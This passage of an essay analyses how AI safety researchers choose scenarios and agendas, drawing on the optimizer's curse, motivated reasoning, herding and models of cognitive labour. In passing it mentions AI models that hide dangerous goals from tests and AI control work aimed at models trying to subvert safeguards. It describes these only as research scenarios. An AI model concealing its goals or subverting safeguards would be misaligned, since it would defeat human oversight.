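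The bias from selecting the highest estimate is weaker when the errors have a common source. Someone who is too optimistic about AI safety work in general will overestimate all five scenarios by the same amount, which doesn't change which one ranks highest. If the errors share three-quarters of their variance, the top estimate averages 1.29 rather than 1.58.

The curse also works across people. Suppose 100 researchers independently estimate the same five scenarios, and each joins the camp that works on the one they rated highest. Each camp then has about 20 members, who on average give their own scenario a leverage of 1.58 and each of the others 0.85. Every camp thinks its scenario has nearly twice the leverage of the alternatives, although all five have equal leverage and nobody is biased. So when people who work on an agenda rate it highly, their ratings are weak evidence for the agenda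 and also weak evidence that they are biased.

### Pulling estimates toward a prior

The standard correction, which statisticians call shrinkage, is to average each estimate with a prior, meaning what a person would have expected before making the estimate. Rougher estimates get less weight. Smith and Winkler recommended a version of this in 2006, and Andrew Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) publishing much the same Bayesian analysis a year later.

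Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for shrinkage in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He was objecting to donors who multiplied several rough guesses, got a very high figure for the good done per dollar, and ranked charities by that figure alone. They defended the figure on the grounds that it was as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky replied that an unbiased estimate can still be a bad guide, because a very high figure from a rough method is more likely to come from a large error than from a remarkable charity.

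His simplest example was a beer-rating website whose formula in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scored 3.97, while one with a hundred of them scored 4.88.

Charity estimates don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used a more general formula, which Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, worked out at GiveWell's request. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate e has standard error σ, then

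adjusted estimate = m + (e − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Karnofsky illustrated the adjustment with an estimate of 10 and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The adjusted estimate is 9.9 if the estimate's standard error is 0.1, 5 if it is 1, and 0.1 if it is 10.

In the example with five equal scenarios, the true values don't vary, so τ is zero and the formula correctly pulls every estimate back to 1. Suppose instead that true leverage varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as the standard error. The top estimate then averages 1.82, but that scenario's true leverage averages only 1.41. Moving the top estimate halfway back to 1 brings its average down to 1.41.

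Levin's multiplier could be adjusted the same way. If its error is about as large as the real variation in such multipliers, it should move halfway back toward 1 on a log scale, from 3 to about 1.73. The years before 2029 would still have the largest decision weight, but only narrowly, because they lose it when the multiplier falls to about 1.67.

The prior is hard to choose, and much can depend on it, as David Barry, one of Karnofsky's commenters, showed. Barry took a published figure of about $100 per life saved for treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed it described a program in the top 5%. If the middle 95% of charities cover a 10,000-fold range of cost-effectiveness, a typical one would need about $4,500 to save a life. If they cover only a tenfold range, it would need about $260.

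Ord also replied to Karnofsky. He agreed that people should adjust estimates toward a prior but thought a bell curve was the wrong prior for some questions. Some health programs do harm, and others pay for themselves, which makes their cost-effectiveness almost unlimited. When a few options are enormously better than the rest, Karnofsky's formula discounts enormous estimates too much.

In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), published on Coverage Critic, Chris Smith is more skeptical of the whole remedy. A wrong-way reduction replaces a hard problem with one that looks tidier but is no easier to solve, and nobody has a reliable way to find the right prior for an unusual charity. Smith also observes that the curse affects intuitive comparisons, since someone who picks the funding opportunity that feels best is still choosing the highest of several uncertain judgments.

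Karnofsky doubted that people could usually make the adjustment with a formula, and he relied on intuition informed by many kinds of evidence. He objected to the common practice of multiplying a suspiciously high estimate by 10% or 20% to be safe, because the size of that discount doesn't depend on how rough the estimate is. But he also didn't think people could take the estimate at face value just because they don't know the prior. Leaving out the prior amounts to assuming that leverage could be anything at all, which nobody believes. For a leverage argument, a reasonable starting point is the average leverage a person gives to all the scenarios they considered, with a heavier discount for the ones they understand least.

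### Wanting one's own work to matter

Shrinking an estimate toward a prior works less well when the errors all go in the same direction, because a person who wants a scenario to matter can also choose a prior that favors it. Karnofsky relied on intuition but conceded that it can hide wishful thinking.

Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Ziva Kunda reviewed the experiments in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) and concluded that people are more likely to reach conclusions they want, but only when they can justify them in a way that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, and they feel objective because they don't notice that the search was one-sided.

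In one of Kunda's own studies, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the health risks as serious. Men showed no such difference, which suggests that the heavy consumers weren't simply starting from different beliefs about caffeine. In a later study with B. R. Sherman, readers whose own habits were under threat judged the research methods less sound than other readers did. They could still tell the stronger parts of the methods from the weaker ones, so they were biased even though they read carefully.

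This kind of reasoning can easily bias leverage estimates. A reader can't change the sample size of a caffeine study, but a leverage estimate multiplies guesses about importance, tractability and neglectedness in a scenario that hasn't happened. A researcher who raises each of the three by 25% could probably defend every increase, and together they nearly double the product (1.25³ = 1.95). If the researcher does this for one of the five equal scenarios, it ranks first about 66% of the time instead of 20%.

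The evidence for motivated reasoning in general is strong, and psychologists have replicated the basic effect repeatedly, across different topics and methods (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, 2025). It is much harder to work out why a particular person reached a particular conclusion. People usually want their existing beliefs to be true, so when an experiment finds a bias, it is often unclear whether the wish or the belief caused it. A recent experiment that measured the two separately found that both contributed.

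Caffeine drinkers aren't estimating the leverage of research agendas, so applying this to AI safety takes a further step. Interpretability researchers try to understand AI models by studying their internal workings. One who thinks this is the most important work in the field may think so because it is their career, or may have chosen the career because they already thought so. They may also belong to one of the unbiased camps in the example above. An outsider who knows only their conclusion can't tell which of these explanations is right.

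### Suspicious convergence

An outsider should be more suspicious when someone concludes that the option they already favored for one goal is also the best for another. Gregory Lewis, a writer on effective altruism, called this suspicious convergence. In his hypothetical example, an opera lover argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When a friend tells him she cares more about human welfare, he concludes that the opera is best for that too.

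Things that are good for the arts may also tend to be good for human welfare, but the best option by one standard is seldom the best by another. If there are ten options and the two standards are unrelated, the same option tops both rankings only 10% of the time. The chance rises if the standards are closely related, there are few options, or one option is far ahead of the others. This kind of coincidence doesn't refute the opera lover's arguments, but it makes bias a more plausible explanation for them.

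A person can judge a leverage argument by whether it supports what they are already doing, or by what would do the most good in the scenario that deserves the most weight. The clearest warning sign that they are using the first standard is that their beliefs change but their plans don't. A researcher who used to expect transformative AI in 2045 and now expects it in 2029 has a strong reason to reconsider every project. If all the projects survive with new justifications, the researcher may have chosen the justifications to fit the projects.

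A commenter on the LessWrong page *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* applied this suspicion to AI safety as a whole. The commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a discussion forum, partly to persuade readers that no other use of money would do as much good as research on safe AI, and that much of the reasoning on the site reaches that conclusion wherever it starts. The commenter didn't necessarily disagree with the conclusion, and a reply added that a conclusion can be suspicious without being wrong.

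*Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* disputes the inference in a related case. It argues that nobody should be surprised if people who care mainly about the distant future and people who care mainly about the present have the same best projects, though it doesn't try to show that they do. A similar defense applies to AI safety work that is useful in many scenarios. If a better way to check whether a model is lying would help both in two years and in fifteen, it isn't odd to favor it on either timeline. The defense is much weaker for a specialized project, such as one that depends on the details of this year's models.

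### Looking where the light is

The streetlight effect in research is the habit of studying what is easy to study. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because that is where he can see. John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that the large majority of AI safety researchers and activists do the same, working on tractable problems rather than on the ones that humanity's survival plausibly depends on.

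Wentworth's main explanation doesn't require any individual to be biased. He imagines two newcomers who each spend a few months on a research topic. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even where humans can't check. She correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance work. Bob chooses debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and produces small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress, funders keep paying him, and over time the field fills up with people like Bob.

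The same selection can happen inside a company. Wentworth describes a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI and also needs a safety strategy. One expert's account of the risks is incompatible with racing, and another's is barely compatible with it. The executive adopts the second account, and the version that reaches the staff is even more favorable to racing.

He adds a psychological explanation, that a researcher gets close to a hard problem, sees no way to begin, flinches, goes back to something easier, and rationalizes this afterward. One common rationalization is to add a simplifying assumption and declare the problem impossible without it, which has the same form as an act-as-if assumption. Outsiders can't easily distinguish an assumption adopted after years of looking for alternatives from one adopted after a few seconds of discomfort.

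Wentworth acknowledges that easy work would also be common if it were the right work, which is a weakness of the selection model. His accusation therefore depends on separate arguments that the popular agendas miss the hard parts of the problem, and he declined to repeat those arguments in the post.

Reviewers on LessWrong disagreed about the post a year later. One gave it a negative score and argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritization by tractability. The reviewer thought most of the post was a person with a taste for physics-style theory complaining that other researchers had different tastes. Wentworth's solution somewhat resembles the opera lover's, since he wants to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who he thinks can make headway on the hard problems. But the reviewer agreed that AI companies have real incentives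 to think alignment is easy. A second reviewer found the post insightful but still thought that people could do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the whole problem.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the man's keys are in the park and a 20% chance that they are under the streetlight. If the keys are where he searches, he has a 5% chance of finding them in the dark park and a 50% chance under the light. Searching the park then succeeds 4% of the time and searching under the light succeeds 10% of the time, so he should stay under the light. If a flashlight raised his 5% chance in the park to 20%, searching there would succeed 16% of the time, and he should go there instead. Wentworth is in effect claiming that some people have a flashlight. With or without one, the man would be wrong to think the keys were probably under the streetlight just because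 he was searching there.

### When skill is a good reason

The best reply to this suspicion is that skill is a real source of leverage. Leverage depends on what a particular person's next unit of work would achieve, and someone who has spent ten years on a subject can do things in it that a newcomer can't. If everyone in a field ignored their training and moved to the most important topic, the field would waste most of its talent. It is therefore unsurprising that experts usually conclude they should keep working on their own subject.

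But a person's skills should change only what that person does. They don't affect how likely a scenario is, or what someone without those skills could achieve in it. This distinction matters when, for example, an interpretability researcher concludes that interpretability is decisive.

Suppose there are two scenarios. In the first, models hide dangerous goals so well that people can find them only by examining the models' internals. In the second, ordinary tests and monitoring would catch the problems. An impartial observer gives the hidden-goals scenario 20% and the other 80%. With invented figures for leverage, and a veteran who is three times as productive as a newcomer at interpretability but no better at monitoring, the options look like this:

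| Work | If goals are hidden (20%) | If tests catch problems (80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, by anyone | 2 | 5 | 0.4 + 4 = 4.4 |
| Interpretability, by a newcomer | 10 | 1 | 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 |
| Interpretability, by the veteran | 30 | 3 | 6 + 2.4 = 8.4 |

The veteran should work on interpretability and the newcomer on monitoring. The veteran can believe this and still think interpretability will probably not be decisive.

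Now suppose the veteran, with no new evidence, comes to assign the hidden-goals scenario a 60% probability. The veteran's own choice stays the same and is still correct, which is one reason the error is hard to notice. But interpretability now looks twice as valuable as monitoring even for a newcomer (6.4 against 3.2), so the veteran will steer students and grants toward it. Every newcomer who follows that advice gives up more than a third of their expected value on the impartial figures.

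The inflated credence can also keep the veteran in interpretability when they should leave. On the impartial figures, they should switch to monitoring if they become less than about 1.6 times as productive as a newcomer at interpretability, perhaps because AI tools have made newcomers almost as good. At a credence of 60%, they would stay even if they were only a little more than half as productive as a newcomer.

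Real cases are harder than this one because expertise can also be a source of evidence. The veteran knows better than most people whether interpretability methods could find a hidden goal, and that knowledge rightly affects the figures of 10 and 30 in the table. But whether future models will hide their goals depends mostly on how companies train them, and the veteran has much less of an advantage in judging that. A good sign that the veteran's estimates reflect expertise is that they can also go down, for instance after a method fails to find a goal that other researchers planted in a model.

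Defenders of interpretability also have an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's skill. In 2019 nobody could be sure whether the odd short stories written by GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, were a first step toward powerful AI or just an amusement, and interpretability may be at a similar stage. That is a fair reason to pursue interpretability while remaining unsure about it, but it doesn't support the claim that interpretability will be decisive.

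An outsider can discount the expert's verdict and still learn from the expert. Suppose a listener gives a 20% chance to the claim that interpretability will be decisive. If an impartial judge would endorse the claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the judge's endorsement should raise the listener's estimate to 50%. If an interpretability researcher would endorse it 95% of the time when it is true and 70% of the time when it is false, the researcher's endorsement should raise the estimate only to about 25%. The researcher's experiments can count for much more than the endorsement, because other people can check them. If the same researcher concluded that interpretability would not be decisive, the listener's estimate should drop to 4%.

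## How separate actors crowd into the same scenario

Someone with an accurate leverage estimate can still choose badly if they forget that other people are making the same estimate. Herding happens when so many actors choose the same scenario that it gets more effort, and the others less, than would be best for the group. Many actors can choose the same scenario without herding. For example, if the best split of a field's 100 researchers puts 56 on one scenario and 56 already work on it, nobody should switch.

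People can crowd into the same scenario without any contact, because each has read the same argument and drawn the same conclusion. They can also copy a colleague's choice because they take it as a sign that the colleague knows something. Or they can depend on the same funders and work on what those funders support, whatever they believe themselves. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they copied each other or followed the funding.

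### A hundred researchers and two scenarios

Suppose 100 researchers have to divide themselves between an early scenario, with a credence of 30%, and a late one, with 70%. Work does three times as much good in the early scenario if that scenario turns out to be real. In both, each extra researcher adds less than the one before. If x researchers prepare for the early scenario they achieve 3 ln(1 + x), and if y prepare for the late one they achieve ln(1 + y), where ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying by the credences gives

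total = 0.9 ln(1 + x) + 0.7 ln(1 + y), with x + y = 100

The first researcher would add 0.62 in the early scenario and 0.49 in the late one, so the leverage argument correctly favors the early scenario. Once that person has chosen it, a second researcher would add only 0.36 there but still 0.49 in the late scenario, so the early scenario no longer has the advantage.

The total is highest, at 6.30, when about 56 researchers prepare for the early scenario and 44 for the late one. At that split, the next researcher would add the same amount in either scenario. If all 100 follow the argument that was right for the first researcher and prepare for the early scenario, the total is 4.15, about a third lower, and nobody prepares for the late scenario, which everyone thinks is 70% likely. The hundredth researcher in the early scenario adds 0.009, but would add 54 times as much as the first person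 in the late scenario.

The field doesn't need to find the exact best split. Dividing the researchers 50–50 loses only 0.2% of the best total, and 80–20 loses 3.4%. Most of the loss comes from leaving a scenario almost empty, and moving one person out of the crowd of 100 raises the total by 11%.

The early scenario has 56% of the decision weight (0.9 out of 1.6) and should get 56% of the researchers. Whenever returns are logarithmic, a scenario's share of the researchers should almost exactly match its share of the decision weight. Having the largest decision weight is therefore a reason to give a scenario the largest group of researchers, but not all of them.

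### When everyone hears the same argument

A leverage argument that relies on an area being neglected weakens as more people act on it. Greenblatt argues for focusing most of the available talent on short timelines partly because few people work on them, which would no longer be true if most of that talent followed the advice.

The 100 researchers can avoid herding if they choose one at a time. If each knows where the earlier ones went and goes where they add the most, they end up at 56–44 with nobody in charge. Herding starts when they choose at the same time or with old information. Suppose a persuasive report reaches all 100 in the same week. Each checks that nobody is working on the early scenario yet, and they all move there. A year later they all read a survey showing that the late scenario is empty, and they all move back. Each person has responded sensibly to the latest figures, but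 the field has never been near the best split.

Philosophers of science have worked on a version of this problem for decades. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives any one chemist the better chance, so they all use it, and they still haven't found the structure.

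In Kitcher's model, a method with n people working on it succeeds with probability p(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ). Here p is the chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly the method responds to more people. With N people in total, the best number to put on the better method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 100 chemists, and that with unlimited effort crystallography would have a 50% chance of finding the structure and model building a 30% chance. With k = 0.05, the formula assigns 55 chemists to crystallography and 45 to model building. The community then has a 74% chance of success, against 50% if everyone uses crystallography. If both methods responded to added chemists ten times more slowly, the formula would assign everyone to crystallography, because 100 chemists would be too few to get much out of either method.

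Kitcher then replaced the high-minded chemists with ones who want a prize. If everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it, each person's odds are poor when a method is crowded, so some people leave. With the same numbers, the prize-seekers settle at a 66–34 split and have a 73% chance of success, almost as high as with the best split. They do better than chemists who each choose the method most likely to be right.

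People in AI safety have an advantage over both groups because many of them learned early to ask how neglected a problem is. To answer that, they need a reasonably accurate picture of what everyone else is doing. Kitcher assumed that all the chemists have one, and *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) tests what happens when they don't.

Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects with the same payoff, one of which needed more people to succeed. When all the scientists could see what everyone else was doing, most worked on the harder project, which was the right use of such a large group. Muldoon and Weisberg then let each scientist see only colleagues within a certain distance, which represented how little two people communicate. A scientist needed a radius of about 24 units to see everyone. At a radius of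 12 or less, most scientists chose the easier project, and below 7 nobody worked on the harder one. Scientists who saw few colleagues acted as if the field were small, and a small field should do the easier project.

The radii apply only to the simulation, and poor information does less harm if returns have a different shape. In the example with logarithmic returns, suppose each researcher in turn looks at two randomly chosen colleagues and moves to the scenario where they would add more if those two were the whole field. The field settles at a split of about 62–38, with a total within 0.2% of the best possible. Two colleagues are enough in this example because the first few people in a scenario matter most. They wouldn't be enough for a scenario that needs dozens of people before anything useful happens.

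### Copying

People often can't assess a scenario themselves, so they look at what better-informed people have chosen. This is reasonable for each person but can lead the whole group to a wrong choice, which economists call an information cascade. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates the mechanism with a choice between two restaurants and mentions academics who pick whatever topic is "hot" as one case.

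A hundred people arrive one at a time and choose between restaurants A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, all equally reliable. People can see where earlier arrivals went but don't know what tips they had. Ninety-nine of the tips favor B, but the person with the only tip for A arrives first and goes to A.

The second person has a tip for B but can infer that the first had a tip for A. The two tips cancel out, so the second person goes to A because of the 51%. The third person learns nothing from that choice, because the second would have gone to A with either tip. The third person therefore faces the same choice and also goes to A, as does everyone after them. All 100 people eat at A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

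Banerjee calls the harm a "herd externality". The second person chose sensibly, but their choice didn't pass on their useful tip to the other 98. If the second person had gone to B, the third would have followed their own tip to B, and everyone else would have gone there too. Banerjee shows that a large enough group can do better on average if its first few members have to choose without seeing one another's choices.

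If each tip is right 70% of the time, the crowd ends up at the worse restaurant about 24% of the time, compared with 30% for one person trusting their own tip. Because people copy each other, a group with 100 tips is only slightly more accurate than one diner. A passer-by who sees all 100 people at A should be 71% sure that A is better, the same as after hearing a single tip for A.

A newcomer to AI safety who notices that ten admired researchers all plan for two-year timelines may be in the passer-by's position, depending on whether the newcomer knows the researchers' reasons. Banerjee's herds form because people see others' choices but not the information behind them. If people could show how strong their evidence was, for example by how much they invested, later arrivals could infer it and wouldn't be misled. Critics thought this made the theory irrelevant to investors, who can usually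 invest any amount. Chari and Kehoe reply in *On the Robustness of Herds* (2002) that herds form again when investors can choose when to act, instead of acting in a fixed order.

Cascades in AI safety are probably weaker than cascades among diners, because researchers publish their arguments and forecasters such as Ord and Lifland publish whole probability distributions. Banerjee also found that herding weakens, but doesn't disappear, when the first person to be right gets a bigger reward, as often happens in science. Still, career choices don't show how confident people are, so someone who took a job in short-timelines research on a 55% hunch looks the same from outside as someone who is 95% sure.

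### Does sharing more evidence help?

Hidden reasons can cause cascades, but the philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in 2007 and 2010 that sharing all the evidence can make matters worse. In Zollman's model, scientists choose between two treatments, one of which succeeds 50% of the time and the other 50.1%. In each round, they run 1,000 trials of the treatment they think is better, and see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Once everyone abandons a treatment, nobody collects more evidence about it.

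If all the scientists see one another's results, a run of bad luck with the better treatment reaches everyone at once, and they may drop it for good. If each scientist hears from only two colleagues, some are likely to stay with the better treatment long enough to win the others back. The less connected community therefore reaches the right answer more often, though more slowly.

Zollman's historical example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs, but his method was unsuited to detecting the relevant kind. On the usual account, his result persuaded the whole field to abandon the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the responsible bacterium in the 1980s.

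The case for limiting communication has since become much weaker. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran Zollman's model with other settings. In a group of six, the advantage of poor connections fell to about two percentage points when the better treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 53%. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected community chose correctly in 99.12% of runs and the poorly connected one in 100%, but they took an average of 20 and 1,977 rounds respectively. A field that may have two years shouldn't accept that much delay for a gain of less than one percentage point.

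*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) used digital text analysis to study English-language research from the decade before Palmer's study. It found that scientists had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published, so his study can't have been the main reason they did so. Ulcer research still lost decades by concentrating on the wrong causes, but this isn't evidence that scientists shared too much.

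Zollman also found that groups do well when their members disagree for a while before settling, and this finding has held up better. Rosenstock and colleagues found that it held across the models they considered. A later review, *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argues that many known ways of improving a team's solutions work by maintaining a variety of solutions for longer.

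*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists exploring a map of research approaches, some more fruitful than others. Followers, who leaned toward approaches others had already tried, did worse than scientists who ignored everyone else. Mavericks, who avoided approaches others had tried, did far better than either. In mixed groups, the mavericks' discoveries also made the followers more productive. The map is deliberately simple, which may overstate the mavericks' advantage, since in real research many approaches are untried for good reasons.

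These learning models apply better to research agendas than to timelines. People learn something about whether interpretability works by spending a year on it, but they learn very little about whether transformative AI will arrive in 2028 by spending a year preparing for it. The case for spreading out across timelines therefore has to rest mainly on diminishing returns, as in the example with 100 researchers.

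### Depending on the same funders

Money can lead people to herd even when nobody changes their mind. Banerjee contrasts his model with one by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in which people herd because they gain by convincing someone else that they are right. Grant applicants have that incentive.

Suppose 50 researchers propose work on the early scenario and 50 propose work on the late one. A funder has money for 50 grants and thinks the early scenario has slightly more leverage. If the funder ranks the proposals by that estimate, all 50 grants go to the early scenario. By the earlier formula, putting all 50 people on one scenario again loses about a third of the best total. The following year, some of the rejected applicants rewrite their proposals to fit the early scenario. An outsider who counts grants could easily mistake one funder's opinion for the considered view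 of 50 researchers and copy it. Several small funders who consult the same few advisers would produce a similar pattern.

A large funder is also in a good position to prevent herding. Kitcher imagined a "philosopher-monarch" who assigns scientists to projects for the good of the whole community, and a funder who can see most of a field comes close to having that power. To prevent herding, the funder would have to judge each proposal by what it adds to the grants already made, instead of ranking proposals in isolation.

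### The objection from finance

The usual case for variety in AI safety research uses the language of investment. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) urged researchers to "hedge our bets" by working under different assumptions, for example about how closely future AI will resemble today's. On this view, MIRI's controversial research was valuable partly because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions.

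Critics reply that investors diversify because they dislike risk and will give up some expected return to reduce it, whereas someone trying to prevent a catastrophe should simply want the lowest probability of catastrophe. Suppose each researcher cuts that probability by 0.009 percentage points by working on the early scenario and by 0.007 by working on the late one. These figures already account for how likely each scenario is, and they stay the same however many researchers join. Putting all 100 researchers on the early scenario cuts the probability by 0.9 points, while an even split cuts it by 0.8, so hedging leaves catastrophe more likely than concentrating on the early scenario.

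The critics are right that reducing variance is no reason to spread out. But the 56–44 split has the highest expected value even without any dislike of risk, because each extra researcher adds less than the one before. The disagreement is about how quickly returns diminish, which strongly affects the best split. The table keeps the weights of 0.9 and 0.7 and changes only the shape of the returns.

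| Effect of doubling the researchers in a scenario | Best split | Loss if all 100 choose the early scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Adds about the same amount each time (logarithmic) | 56–44 | 34% |
| Multiplies the value by 1.41 (square root) | 62–38 | 21% |
| Multiplies the value by 1.87 | 93–7 | Under 1% |
| Doubles the value (constant returns) | 100–0 | None |

Herding does little harm if returns barely diminish. The one-third loss in the original example therefore depends on its assumption of logarithmic returns, and nobody has measured how quickly returns diminish in AI safety.

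Krakovna also argued that variety makes it more likely that at least some researchers will be right, a reason that doesn't depend on disliking risk. Suppose one approach has a 30% chance of solving a problem and another, independent approach has a 20% chance. A second team on the first approach adds nothing if it would succeed or fail along with the first team, but moving it to the weaker approach raises the chance of at least one success from 30% to 44%. This is also a case of diminishing returns, since duplicating an approach adds little once somebody is pursuing it competently.

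Even when returns are constant rather than diminishing, people should spread out and specialize if their skills differ enough, as the interpretability veteran and the newcomer did.

### When agreement is evidence

Another defense of crowding is that experienced people may agree because they have seen and understood the same evidence. A consensus among people who have spent years on a problem should count for more than a newcomer's wish for variety.

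Agreement among researchers counts for more if they reached their view separately. Starting from even odds, one judge who is right 70% of the time should move a listener to 70%. Two independent judges who agree should move the listener to 84%, and three to 93%. The 100 diners moved the passer-by only to 71%. It helps to know whether the researchers started from different assumptions, and whether they formed their views before learning what the others thought. Agreement after years of separate work is much stronger evidence than agreement among people who arrived through the same reading list.

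Even a well-founded consensus about the evidence doesn't settle who should work on what. All 100 researchers in the example correctly agree on every number, but 44 of them should still work on the scenario with the lower weight. Kitcher illustrates this with continental drift. Most geologists rejected the theory in the 1920s and 1930s because apparently rigorous calculations showed that it would require impossibly large forces. A few, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing it. Kitcher thinks geology was better off with them, even if the evidence of the time made their choice look unreasonable.

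### Economies of scale

The remaining defense of crowding is that large groups can share tools, train newcomers and check each other's work in ways small ones can't, and someone working alone on a neglected scenario may achieve nothing. AI safety is tiny compared with the rest of machine learning, so returns may not have started diminishing yet.

Kitcher also considered this possibility, replacing the first curve with one that rises slowly, speeds up once a method has a critical mass of people, and flattens out when it has all the people it can use. If each method needs less than half of the workforce to reach its full potential, the community should staff both properly. If either method needs the entire workforce or more, everyone should join the better one. In between, dividing can still be better, as long as the methods are about equally promising. The objection therefore holds for a field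 too small to staff even one option properly. A larger field should have fewer groups, each big enough to work, but still more than one.

Economies of scale also make it harder to leave an overcrowded method. In the chemists' example, crystallography has a 50% chance of success and model building has a 30% chance, but suppose that each method now needs 30 people to reach its full potential. If all 100 chemists are using crystallography, one who wants the prize has a 0.5% chance of winning by staying and about a 0.1% chance by leaving alone to build models, so nobody leaves. If a laboratory of six moves together, each member has about a 0.52% chance. Others then gain by following one at a time, until 63 chemists use crystallography and 37 build models. Both methods are then fully staffed, and the community has an 80% chance of success instead of 50%.

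The hundredth chemist on a method that needs 30 adds nothing, so one who cared only about finding the structure would leave even if no one else did. But people with salaries and reputations to protect may reasonably wait until others leave too. Kitcher concluded that a community benefits from having some laboratory directors who can bring their whole group along when they change direction.

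## What is known about where AI safety effort goes

Nobody has published a breakdown of AI safety work by the scenario it prepares for. There are counts of the field's staff and papers, funders' reports of what they spend, and statements from some of the field's leaders about what they would change, but these are only indirect evidence of whether the field has herded.

### People

The most complete headcount, from September 2025, estimates that about 600 people work full-time in technical AI safety research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, compared with roughly 300 and 100 in 2022. The 2025 figures come from finding organizations that work on AI safety and estimating each one's full-time staff from its website.

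The technical list gives every organization one label. Interpretability has about 120 people, evaluations (tests of what AI models can do and how they behave) have 100, and general work on the safety of language models has about 80. The largest group, about 210 people, is labeled "miscellaneous" and covers training programs and Google DeepMind's safety staff.

These labels describe kinds of work, so it is hard to tell from them which scenario a person has in mind. An interpretability researcher building a lie detector for next year's models would get the same label as one working on a theory that needs ten years. Only two labels come close to naming a scenario. Lock-in risk, the danger that some group or set of values becomes permanently entrenched, has two people, and brain-like AI has one.

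The numbers are also unreliable. Because each organization gets a single label, all 40 of Anthropic's technical safety staff count as interpretability researchers. The list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that the center's count should be about 18, not 10, that many academics do safety work without calling it that, and that the list left out many Chinese groups. A member of a Cambridge research center thought its count was too high, because only about a quarter of the 25 listed staff worked on the relevant risks.

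The 2025 count is also quickly becoming outdated. By one estimate, AI safety research fellowships will graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the number counted in the whole field in 2025.

### Papers

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 (about 35) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,300). People missing from the headcount, including academics, probably wrote many of them.

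Silva's own complaint is about whose harms the field studies. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the AI ethics papers, and just 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Part of that gap comes from the sorting, because each paper could belong to only one class and Silva's definition of ethics already included discrimination.

*Brainrot* (2026) sorts papers on generative AI by the threat they address, which is closer to a threat model. Discrimination and hate speech is one of its two leading topics, along with "information hazards". Far fewer papers address malicious actors, and only 10 of 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to people's minds, such as addiction or loss of skills. Discrimination is therefore a leading topic of safety research in this count and almost absent from the other, because the researchers defined "safety"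 differently.

### Looking for a count by scenario

In the forum post *Mapping AI safety orgs to threat models*, someone asked whether anyone had matched organizations to failures such as misalignment, misuse and gradual disempowerment, but nobody replied.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the latest edition of a survey of research agendas, is the nearest thing to a measure of where AI safety effort goes. The reviewers guessed how pessimistic a view of alignment each agenda implies. They labeled 25 of 74 agendas "average case", 19 "pessimistic" and 18 "worst case", and left 12 unlabeled. Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble is an average-case agenda. AI control is a worst-case agenda because it aims to get useful work safely out of models that are actively trying to subvert the safeguards.

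About half of the papers under the labeled agendas fall under the average case, and about a quarter fall under each of the others. If those labels are right, technical researchers have spread out across different assumptions about how hard alignment is.

But the labels are guesses. According to *Methodology*, the reviewers' account of how they worked, they left out misuse, policy and strategy, and mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". One researcher complained that *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* invented titles for three of their outputs and listed a critique that doesn't exist, apparently because a language model had filled in the entries. The labels also leave out dates, so they don't show whether people are preparing for 2028 or 2040.

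The reviewers also matched agendas to a list of core alignment problems. They found 24 agendas that might help with specifying human values and only 6 that might help with corrigibility, which means getting an AI system to accept correction and shutdown. Researchers may be avoiding the harder problem, as Wentworth's streetlight argument predicts, or human values may come up in more kinds of research.

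### Money

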